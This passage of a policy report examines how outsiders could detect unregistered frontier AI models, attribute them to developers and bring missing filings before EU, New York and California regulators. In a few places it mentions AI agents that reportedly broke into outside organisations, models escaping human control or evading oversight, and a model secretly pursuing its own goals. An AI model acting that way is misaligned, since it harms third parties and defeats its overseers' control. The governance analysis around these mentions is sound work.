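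The record should grade each claim separately, since an investigator may be almost sure of the model's family but unsure of its version. Xi graded his conclusions about three models that were no longer on their platforms. He tentatively linked Cypher to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with medium confidence, made a looser guess about Owl that later proved right (it was LongCat-2.0), and recorded "cannot attribute" for Aurora. Percentages are better still, because they can be used to score an investigator's accuracy. If an investigator gives each of 20 claims a 70% chance of being true and only eight are, readers have reason to put less trust in that investigator's next 70% estimate.

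Scoring works only if the investigator can prove what the prediction was. Xi recommends computing a SHA-256 digest of the written conclusion and posting the digest on a public channel that dates its entries. A digest is a 64-character string that a program calculates from a file. It doesn't reveal the file's contents, but changing even one letter produces a different digest. Once the developer comes forward, the investigator publishes the file and anyone can check that it matches the digest.

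The investigator should add a long random string to the file before computing its digest. If the file contains only "Zhipu", anyone can guess its contents by computing the digest of every developer's name. The investigator should also number the deposits and eventually open all of them. Otherwise, someone could deposit a prediction for each of ten developers and reveal only the correct one.

### From a hidden model to a missing filing

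The 77% in the worked example is the probability that a company is hiding a covered model, but the company may still have filed everything the law requires. To show that a sighted model lacks a required filing, an investigator has to answer four questions, each harder for outsiders to answer than the last.

| Question | What outsiders can do | Who knows for certain |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model exist? | Query it, or find it in a paper or leak | The developer and anyone with access |
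| Who built it? | Often identify the family, seldom the exact version | The developer, and usually the platform |
| Is it covered? | Estimate its compute, often to within a factor of ten | The developer; the regulator, if it sees the training records |
| Did the developer file? | Ask, or check a public list if there is one | The developer and the regulator |

Uncertainty accumulates from one question to the next. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an investigator is 95% sure the model exists, 90% sure who built it if it does, and 60% sure it is covered if both are true. The chance that this developer has a covered model is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60, or 51%. If 30% of developers in that position fail to file, the chance of a missing filing is about 15%. The investigator could reasonably publish the attribution, but should not publish an accusation that the developer failed to file.

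In the EU, a provider may not have had to file yet, for two reasons. First, providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a guide to the EU AI Act. Second, the Act covers only models on the EU market. That includes a model its provider has built into its own product, and perhaps one that another company has built into a product sold in the EU, but nobody has tested the latter reading.

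Normally only the regulator can answer the last question, because a filing leaves no trace in the model or the developer's public activity. Even if the developer shows a copy of the filing, only the regulator can confirm when it arrived.

### How a case reaches the European Commission

An outside researcher who suspects an unregistered model has no obvious way to start the EU procedure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three reporting tools. Anyone may use the complaint tool, but it is for infringements by providers of AI systems, meaning the products built on models. The whistleblower tool is for people who work with providers, and the third tool is for companies that build on general-purpose models. The complaint tool fits best when the developer also sells its own chatbot, because the AI Office supervises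 systems whose provider also makes the underlying model.

The Future of Life Institute points to Article 85 of the Act as another possible route. The article lets anyone complain to a national market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account and can ask the Commission to use its powers. It is unclear whether the complaint can be about a model or only about a product.

The route designed for this problem is an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who took up their posts on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk, which include the compute threshold. The alerts are meant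 to make the AI Office aware of models that it should possibly classify as having systemic risk, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, a copy of the Act's explanatory text.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the steps for an alert. Members of the scientific panel can prepare one on their own initiative, but a majority, at least 31 of the 60, must approve it. The AI Office then has two weeks to act on the alert or close it. It can ask for more information, and the two weeks don't start until the alert is complete.

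An outsider can't issue an alert but can give evidence to any of the panel's members, whose names are all public. If at least three members request it, the panel's chair can also ask for a hearing to gather evidence from stakeholders. The list of participants and the conclusions must be public. The evidence needs to identify the model's provider, because an alert must give the provider's point of contact. Strong evidence that some unknown company has a model above the threshold would therefore be hard to turn into a valid alert.

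### What the Commission can demand

The AI Office usually begins with what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, and turns to its formal powers if those aren't enough. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act allows the Office to request documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. In a registration case, it could ask for the training compute, how the provider calculated it, and when the provider first expected to cross the threshold. The request must set a deadline and state the fines for false or incomplete answers.

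Article 91 applies only to providers. It doesn't let the Commission compel a gateway such as OpenRouter to name the company behind a codename, or a cloud company to say how many chips a customer rented. These companies might cooperate voluntarily, but if they don't, the Commission needs to know which provider to ask. Publicly attributing a model to its provider is therefore useful to the regulator even if it can't show a violation.

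The first prominent case of this kind concerns safety incidents, not registration. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents after their AI agents broke into outside organisations. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The original report, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), raises the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape from testing. According to Constantin, lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the Commission may also struggle to demand answers about a model used only internally.

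If the answers are inadequate, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting the board of national representatives. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request access to the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure and anything else the provider's own staff can use. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

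In a dispute over the threshold, the documents would probably be more useful than the evaluation. The weights would show exactly how many parameters the model has, which outsiders can only estimate, but the number of training tokens has to come from training records.

Once the Commission knows of an un-notified model with systemic risk, Article 52 allows but doesn't require it to designate the model. Recital 113 covers both a model that nobody knew about and one whose provider failed to notify. Designation puts the model under the systemic-risk rules but doesn't punish the provider for failing to notify.

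Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up could face a fine larger than its annual revenue. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, which could be difficult if the provider made a reasonable estimate just below the threshold. Article 101 applies to infringements of "the relevant provisions" without naming missed notifications. The Future of Life Institute thinks it highly plausible that these provisions include the duty to notify.

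Before fining a provider, the European Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The Commission has five years from the end of a continuing infringement to impose a fine. Each formal step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement.

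The Commission does not appear to have announced the designation of any un-notified model between 2 August and early December 2026. It also does not appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. The Commission's page on the scientific panel, updated on 5 November, records a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control but mentions no alert. The Commission's public enforcement steps have mainly been requests for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the first of these concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

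Even so, some providers may not have filed. The compliance dialogues are private, so the public might never learn that a provider notified late after a warning. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes that the AI Office expected recipients of its August requests to have already checked whether their models met the systemic-risk criteria. The requests may therefore have prompted some late notifications.

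### New York and California

From January 2027, New York's Department of Financial Services will have a simpler case to prove. Even outsiders will be able to tell from its public list that a company hasn't filed, so the hard part would be showing that the company trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP.

The penalty for not filing is small. At $1,000 a day, not filing for a full year would cost $365,000, less than 0.1% of revenue for a company that only just qualifies. Davis Wright Tremaine also describes penalties of $1 million for failing to report or giving inaccurate information, rising to $3 million for later violations. The department can write its own rules, and developers that redact a published document must keep the full version for five years. Nothing in the law firm's guide suggests that the department could demand a model's weights, as the European Commission can.

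California has no disclosure statement requirement to enforce, and the agency overseeing its law lacks New York's broad power to make rules. California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Failing to file isn't a critical safety incident, so it's unclear whether the public could report it through the channel New York must create for reporting incidents.

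Both laws could also face a federal challenge. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a presidential order directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's preference for minimal regulation.

### Legal limits on collecting evidence

Some uses of publicly available information can still be unlawful. A platform's terms are a contract, and an investigator who breaks them can lose their account or be sued. OpenRouter, for example, restricts testing of anonymous models.

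The terms can also affect trade-secret claims. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive generally lets people learn a secret by studying or testing a product that is available to the public. But a company might argue that an investigator who accepted a ban on reverse engineering gave up that freedom. The directive has a separate exception for revealing illegal activity in the public interest. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation. It doesn't give the same protection to someone who posts the secret online.

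The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to job histories and social media accounts even when people have made them public themselves. Someone who compiles a file on named engineers needs a legal basis, should collect no more than necessary, and usually has to tell the engineers, although countries make exceptions for journalism and research. Reworr's test of whether safety testers go quiet before a launch involved tracking about 30 named people. An investigator could often record only totals, such as how many researchers left a team in a given month, and delete the names.

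The AI Office promises to treat reports confidentially, but under the European Commission's 2026 procedural rules, people who volunteer documents agree that the accused provider's side may see them. The provider's side can get access only after the Commission has sent its preliminary findings. The provider's outside lawyers and experts can then normally see the full file, while the provider receives redacted versions of the documents cited against it. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosing it would do too much harm. An investigator with a leaked document should therefore remove anything that identifies the source before sending it, and clearly mark confidential passages.

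### Publishing early or reporting first

In the worked example, an investigator who published the names of all the flagged companies would accuse three innocent developers for every two guilty ones. Even at 77%, nearly one accusation in four would be false. A company wrongly accused of hiding a model could lose customers or investors, and it couldn't easily clear its name if the regulator refused to discuss filings. It might also sue for defamation. False accusations would also give regulators less reason to take later investigators seriously.

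There are still good reasons to publish quickly. Anonymous models can vanish within days, and independent measurements, like those Davis and Xi each made of Ox Alpha, are possible only while the model is available. Publication may also bring forward people with better evidence, and it helps users, who may be sending private data to a company they can't identify. An investigator who reports privately may never hear back. The AI Office's two-week deadline for the panel's alerts doesn't apply to an outsider's letter.

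For the claim that a filing is missing, reporting privately makes more sense than publishing. The regulator can check its own records in minutes, whereas publication can't establish whether the developer filed and may warn one that didn't to alter its listings or withdraw the model. Waiting does little legal harm, since the Commission has years to impose a fine, and dated copies will preserve the evidence even if the developer changes the originals.

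The two claims don't have to be published together. An investigator can publish a well-supported attribution and a compute estimate with its full error range immediately, and privately ask the developer and the regulator whether a filing was due and whether the developer made it. It is better to deposit a weak attribution, like Xi's for Big Pickle, under seal than to publish it.

The investigator should also set a date for publishing the rest, as security researchers do when they give a company 90 days to fix a flaw. If nobody has answered by then, the published account can say that the model appears to be above the threshold and that neither the company nor the regulator confirmed a filing. It shouldn't treat their silence as evidence of a violation, because the Commission also declines to discuss models whose providers may have notified it on time.

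## Estimating the chance of finding a model that outsiders cannot use

The most reliable ways of identifying a model depend on its answers or token counts, and outsiders can't collect either from an internal-only model or a covert project. An internal-only model usually belongs to a well-known company that will release it, or something built on it, within months. A covert project won't release its model, and an investigator may not know that the organisation behind it exists.

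### How far ahead internal models are

In July 2026 the America First Policy Institute estimated that, early that year, internal-only models were about two months ahead of the best public ones in capability. A model can stay hidden for longer than two months and still have only a two-month lead, because rivals keep releasing better models in the meantime. The institute's paper gives no calculation for the figure, so it is best treated as an informed judgement.

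Two other estimates are close to it. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a blog post from the research group Redwood Research, Buck judges that an employee's inside information is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. That information includes safety methods and company plans as well as models. METR's assessment of Anthropic uses benchmark scores to estimate that the company's unreleased Model 4 was seven to nine weeks ahead of the public Opus 5.5, at Anthropic's recent rate of improvement. This is the best evidence of the three, although it covers one company at one moment.

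How long a model stays hidden varies much more. According to Buck, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept the work behind o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. Anthropic published test results for Mythos one month after its staff began using it. Buck thinks competition has shortened these delays, but that a company far ahead of its rivals could wait longer. The America First Policy Institute thinks the delays are probably growing, because companies now give some models to selected partners first. Both could be right if partners are getting models sooner and the public later.

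A simple calculation shows how the delay affects the chance of discovery. If outsiders have a probability q of learning about an internal model in any month, the chance that they learn of it within m months is

1 − (1 − q)^m.

Nobody knows the real value of q, so this example uses an invented rate of 5%. At that rate, an investigator would find 10% of models within two months, 46% within a year and 71% within two years. The investigator would probably miss a model that its developer launches after two months, but the launch would reveal it anyway. A model that its developer never launches is more likely to leak eventually, though perhaps long after a filing was due.

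Developers may stop releasing their best models. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports what AI researchers expected companies to do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. One participant expected companies to keep a large model to themselves and sell cheaper ones distilled from it. The large model would be harder to find through the distilled ones because EU rules exclude its training compute from a distilled model's compute total.

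Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a company can use its best model to automate its own research, which increases its lead and gives it a reason to hold back releases. Some models might then never be released. They warn that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could gain access to a company's resources by doing the company's research, and that a company could accumulate enough economic and political power to threaten democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed.

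This is mostly a forecast, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge how little outsiders know about internal use. Anthropic's release of Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with reduced capabilities in some areas, suggests that companies still have strong commercial reasons to sell their best work. But some of their recommendations would be useful even if the forecast is wrong. Stix and colleagues want companies to test models for scheming before staff use them, limit who has access, set up oversight boards and plan for emergencies with governments. They also want companies to share information about internal models with selected government agencies. That would help regulators, but not members of the public, find an unregistered model.

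### Why rules tied to release miss internal models

The voluntary US framework provides for government access in the 30 days before a planned release, so it sets no access period for a model that its developer doesn't plan to release. It also mentions models "under development", but the America First Policy Institute finds it unclear whether officials can test them.

The June 2026 export controls had a similar gap. According to a reportedly leaked copy of the government's letter, they named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but no successors. Anthropic had to stop its own foreign staff from using those two models. Some reports suggest that it finished training a successor to Mythos later that month, and the letter would not have barred those staff from using the new model.

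*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes a circular problem in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025. The bill would let officials demand code, training data and model weights from developers of advanced systems. But officials can only ask companies they know to be covered, and they may need the companies' own information to know which ones are. The bill's ban on unapproved deployment applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody.

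Under the EU AI Act, a company that gave its European staff a coding assistant based on an unreleased model might have to notify the Commission. Kwon and Casper note that putting an AI system into service includes supplying it for the provider's "own use". Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory text, treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into such a system. Kwon and Casper think the exemption for scientific research is too narrow to cover everyday commercial development. Nobody has tested the argument, and it would be weaker for a company that used the model only outside Europe.

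California's SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model that only its staff use. But a large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must review those assessments before it uses a model "extensively" internally, and its incident reports must state whether internal use was involved. Every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments.

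Kwon and Casper point out that the law doesn't define "extensively". The state receives summaries without the underlying test data and has no independent way to check them. A company without revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence, doesn't count as a large developer, so it doesn't have to send summaries.

Reports every three months may also arrive too late. If a company uses a model internally for two months before launching it, the whole period has a one-in-three chance of falling between two reports. The state would then not read about the model until after its public launch.

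### Three proposals for covering internal models

The America First Policy Institute's simplest proposal is to extend the voluntary US framework. Officials would get access to a new model as soon as it equalled or beat the company's best existing model on the government's classified benchmarks, whether or not the company planned to release it. This would need no new law, but a company that wanted to hide a model could decline.

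The institute also suggests that the president could make such access compulsory for top companies. This might be a heavy burden, because a company that keeps improving its models could have to give the government access to a new version every few weeks. The president would need some legal basis beyond Executive Order 14409, which does not authorise mandatory licensing. Wider access would also give foreign spies more places to try to steal the model, and theft is one of the institute's main worries.

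Its third proposal is for companies to report regularly on their internal models' benchmark scores, the computing power devoted to them, and any security weaknesses. The reports might be monthly, and could be voluntary or compulsory. Monthly reports would include every model that stayed internal for two months.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) examine the main objections to such reports. Details of a model's origins could reveal a new training run to competitors long before launch. If a company publicly reported moving more computing to internal research, its rivals might feel they had to do the same. Some of the relevant benchmarks are also expensive and hard to run reliably.

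Charnock and colleagues think companies can avoid most of these problems by giving regulators the sensitive details in confidence and publishing only summaries, some of them after a delay. To limit the burden, companies could report benchmark scores after each major update to an internal model, or every 90 days if that came sooner. Confidential reporting seems a reasonable way to protect trade secrets, since a regulator looking for missing filings doesn't need the information to be public. But somebody would still have to check whether the reports are true, as Kwon and Casper point out.

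None of the three proposals would reveal a company the government had never heard of, because officials have to know whom to ask.

### What a covert project has to hide

A covert project can do without an API, research papers and job adverts, but it still needs chips, electricity, buildings and people. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways one country could look for these in another without its consent. The table adds how much of the evidence is likely to be public.

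| What to watch | Possible sign | How a project could evade it | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Cooling equipment and heat in satellite images | Build underground or release heat into a lake | Partly; companies sell detailed images |
| Electricity | Consumption that fits a large computing site | Build inside a power plant | Seldom; a state may need spies or sensors |
| Chip shipments | Imports far above what known sites need | Use older or locally made chips | Partly, through trade records and court cases |
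| Money | Large or unusual payments for AI hardware | Pay through shell companies | No; banks report them confidentially |
| People | An employee, contractor or neighbour reports the site | Keep the team small and isolated | Only if the report reaches the press |

A developer that can train slowly is harder to spot because it needs fewer chips and less power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need up to 7 megawatts, or perhaps 14 with servers and cooling. Such a cluster could pass the EU's threshold in a month and New York's in under ten months. Surveys of AI data centres concentrate on the biggest sites and miss many below 100 megawatts. Reaching New York's threshold in one month would take ten times as many chips and about 140 megawatts, which is much harder to hide.

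Official paperwork can reveal a site before anyone builds it. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes Bloomberg's reporting on approvals by local authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai. One state-owned site was to have about 80,500 of the chips, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 36 days. The approvals show what the builders planned, but not that the chips arrived or that anyone trained a model on them.

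Purchasing records can name much smaller buyers. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, includes a contract that Minzu University of China awarded for a facial-recognition server. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* mentions a tool that some of its author's acquaintances in Ukraine built to search the government's procurement website and estimate the country's computing capacity. A covert project that buys privately wouldn't appear in these records.

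Chip smuggling gives a rough idea of how much hidden hardware public evidence can reveal. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, which is about 45% of the central estimate but less than a fifth of the upper figure.

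Prosecutions over chip shipments can't be used to estimate the share of covert models that outsiders would find. Prosecutors can seize records that private investigators will never see, and their cases often become public only after the chips are gone. Evidence of a shipment also doesn't show what the buyer did with the chips.

Countries that agree to inspections can learn much more. Wasil and colleagues describe visits to data centres, chip factories and developers, as well as chips that report their location or unauthorised use. Engineers could also attach separate monitoring devices to chips, although much of this technology has yet to be built or tested. Checks on chips could show how much compute a training run used, which satellite images can't show. But they work only on chips that inspectors know about, so someone still has to look for undeclared sites using cruder methods. Both approaches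 rely partly on insiders, who may know about sites that inspectors haven't visited.

### How much compute a country could hide

The best-known estimate for a covert project comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In July 2026, it published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In a supplement on covert projects, it estimates that China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the US getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The group gives an 80% chance that the true figure falls within this range.

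The estimate assumes that China runs the diversion well and starts a year before the agreement, and that the US government carries out the project's policies competently. The two countries would trace existing chips and move them to sites that both could inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, says that investigators would find most chips in huge data centres and trace the rest through the records of companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. It puts the share of chips they would miss at 1.5%.

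A small share of the world's chips could still train a very large model. The scenario assumes the world will have the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, so the range is equivalent to 200,000 to 2.8 million H100s. Even 200,000 could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about two weeks. The project expects a covert effort to progress slowly because it would have much less compute than everyone else, but the effort could still exceed New York's threshold.

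Judging by the smuggling figures, the estimate depends heavily on the treaty. The world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025, so 660,000 smuggled chips would be 3.3% of the total, over twice the top of the project's range. The comparison is loose, because the smuggled chips presumably went to many buyers and investigators have documented almost half of them. But it fits the project's assumption that a treaty would make chips much harder to hide than export controls do now.

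The estimate is of little use for unregistered models in general, because it covers only hidden chips and a company can train an unregistered model on chips that everybody knows about. Outside a treaty, the company could rent them from a cloud provider. More efficient algorithms would also reduce the number of chips a covert project needed. Some readers of *AI 2040* think this is a serious weakness in any plan based on counting chips, although the AI Futures Project also proposes slowing research on algorithms. The team's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain about the estimate.

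How much hidden compute to tolerate under an agreement is a political question. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, makes a similar point about the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. The US and the Soviet Union disagreed about how many inspections they needed, and both sides' numbers depended more on how much doubt their governments would tolerate than on any technical finding. The treaty they signed left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

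### Would a secret project leak?

One reason to expect discovery is that a large project needs many people. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers a developer that spreads its chips across tens of thousands of small sites to avoid building a visible data centre. Technicians would have to visit every site, and MIRI, a research institute that favours halting advanced AI development, thinks the developer could not guarantee that no technician would report the project.

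If each of n people independently has a probability p of reporting the project, the chance that nobody does is (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.2%, a project of 1,000 people has a 14% chance of staying secret, while a team of 50 has a 90% chance. These numbers are invented too, and people's decisions aren't really independent, since one arrest could deter a whole team from reporting. But they show why workforce size matters so much.

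AI may shrink that workforce. The America First Policy Institute cites Anthropic's report that its staff each wrote eight times as much production code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had on average before 2025, with AI writing more than 80% of it. If AI takes over much of the research, a covert developer will need fewer of the people most likely to understand what it is doing. Unless it rents its chips, it will still need people to install and repair them. Secrecy is therefore most plausible for a small company with a cloud contract and least plausible for a government building large new sites.

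A leak may also never reach the public. The Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people, and Soviet spies learned about it years before most Americans did. AI companies' secrets currently spread fairly easily. Company researchers tell Buck things that seem to be leaks of important proprietary information, and some companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors. But Buck expects this gossip to stop if AI progress speeds up sharply and companies become more secretive.

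### Protected whistleblowers

Whistleblower laws try to make leaks less dangerous for insiders by barring employers from punishing them for reporting suspected wrongdoing through a legally recognised channel. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates on their investigations. Its protections apply to employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. According to a legislative analysis by the California State Assembly, an amendment removed contractors from the protections. That could exclude some of the people who build and maintain data centres. In January 2026, before New York's final amendments, Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act.

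Some authorities also pay for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. Wasil and colleagues cite three people who received $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch, which paid a $415 million settlement. The same arrangement would give people little incentive to report missing filings in New York, where a full year's fine is $365,000 and the largest award would be about $110,000.

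A whistleblower's report isn't open-source intelligence, because the whistleblower has access that others lack. Whistleblowers often owe their employer confidentiality and may be protected only when they report to particular people. An outside investigator who asks an engineer for internal documents could expose both of them to legal action, and should instead direct the engineer to a lawyer or an official channel. If a newspaper later publishes the story, anyone may use the article, but they still can't check its source.

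An insider may also know only part of what a regulator needs. An engineer can confirm that a model exists and how many chips trained it without knowing whether the company's lawyers filed a notification, and a lawyer may know about the filing but not the compute. Still, a whistleblower who reports only that a model exists gives the regulator a specific question to ask.

### How detectable each situation is

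The table gives the delay before outsiders notice or identify a model. "Measured" means an entry is based on at least one documented case or test, which may not be typical.

| Situation | Likeliest first signal | Probable delay | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold openly but not filed | The launch (judgement) | None for the model; weeks or months for a useful compute estimate (judgement) | Strong on the developer, often too imprecise on compute (judgement) |
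| Anonymous release | A new codename in a catalogue (measured) | Up to a day to notice with daily copies (judgement); three days to attribute Ox Alpha, more than nine months without confirmation for Big Pickle (measured) | Good on the model family, poor on the exact version (measured in a few cases) |
| Inside a product under another name | Answers that match another developer's model, or a stray model name (measured) | Weeks or months (judgement) | Fingerprints caught 95% of substitutes in an easy trial (measured); probably fewer in practice (judgement) |
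| Internal-only model | A launch, or an earlier leak or published credit (measured) | One to ten months in Buck's three examples; up to four years for Anthropic's "Unreleased 2022" (measured) | Strong on existence if the developer confirms it, weak on compute (judgement) |
| Covert project | An insider's report or unexplained chip purchases (judgement) | Unknown, possibly years (judgement) | Weak; usually shows an ability to train a model, not that one exists (judgement) |
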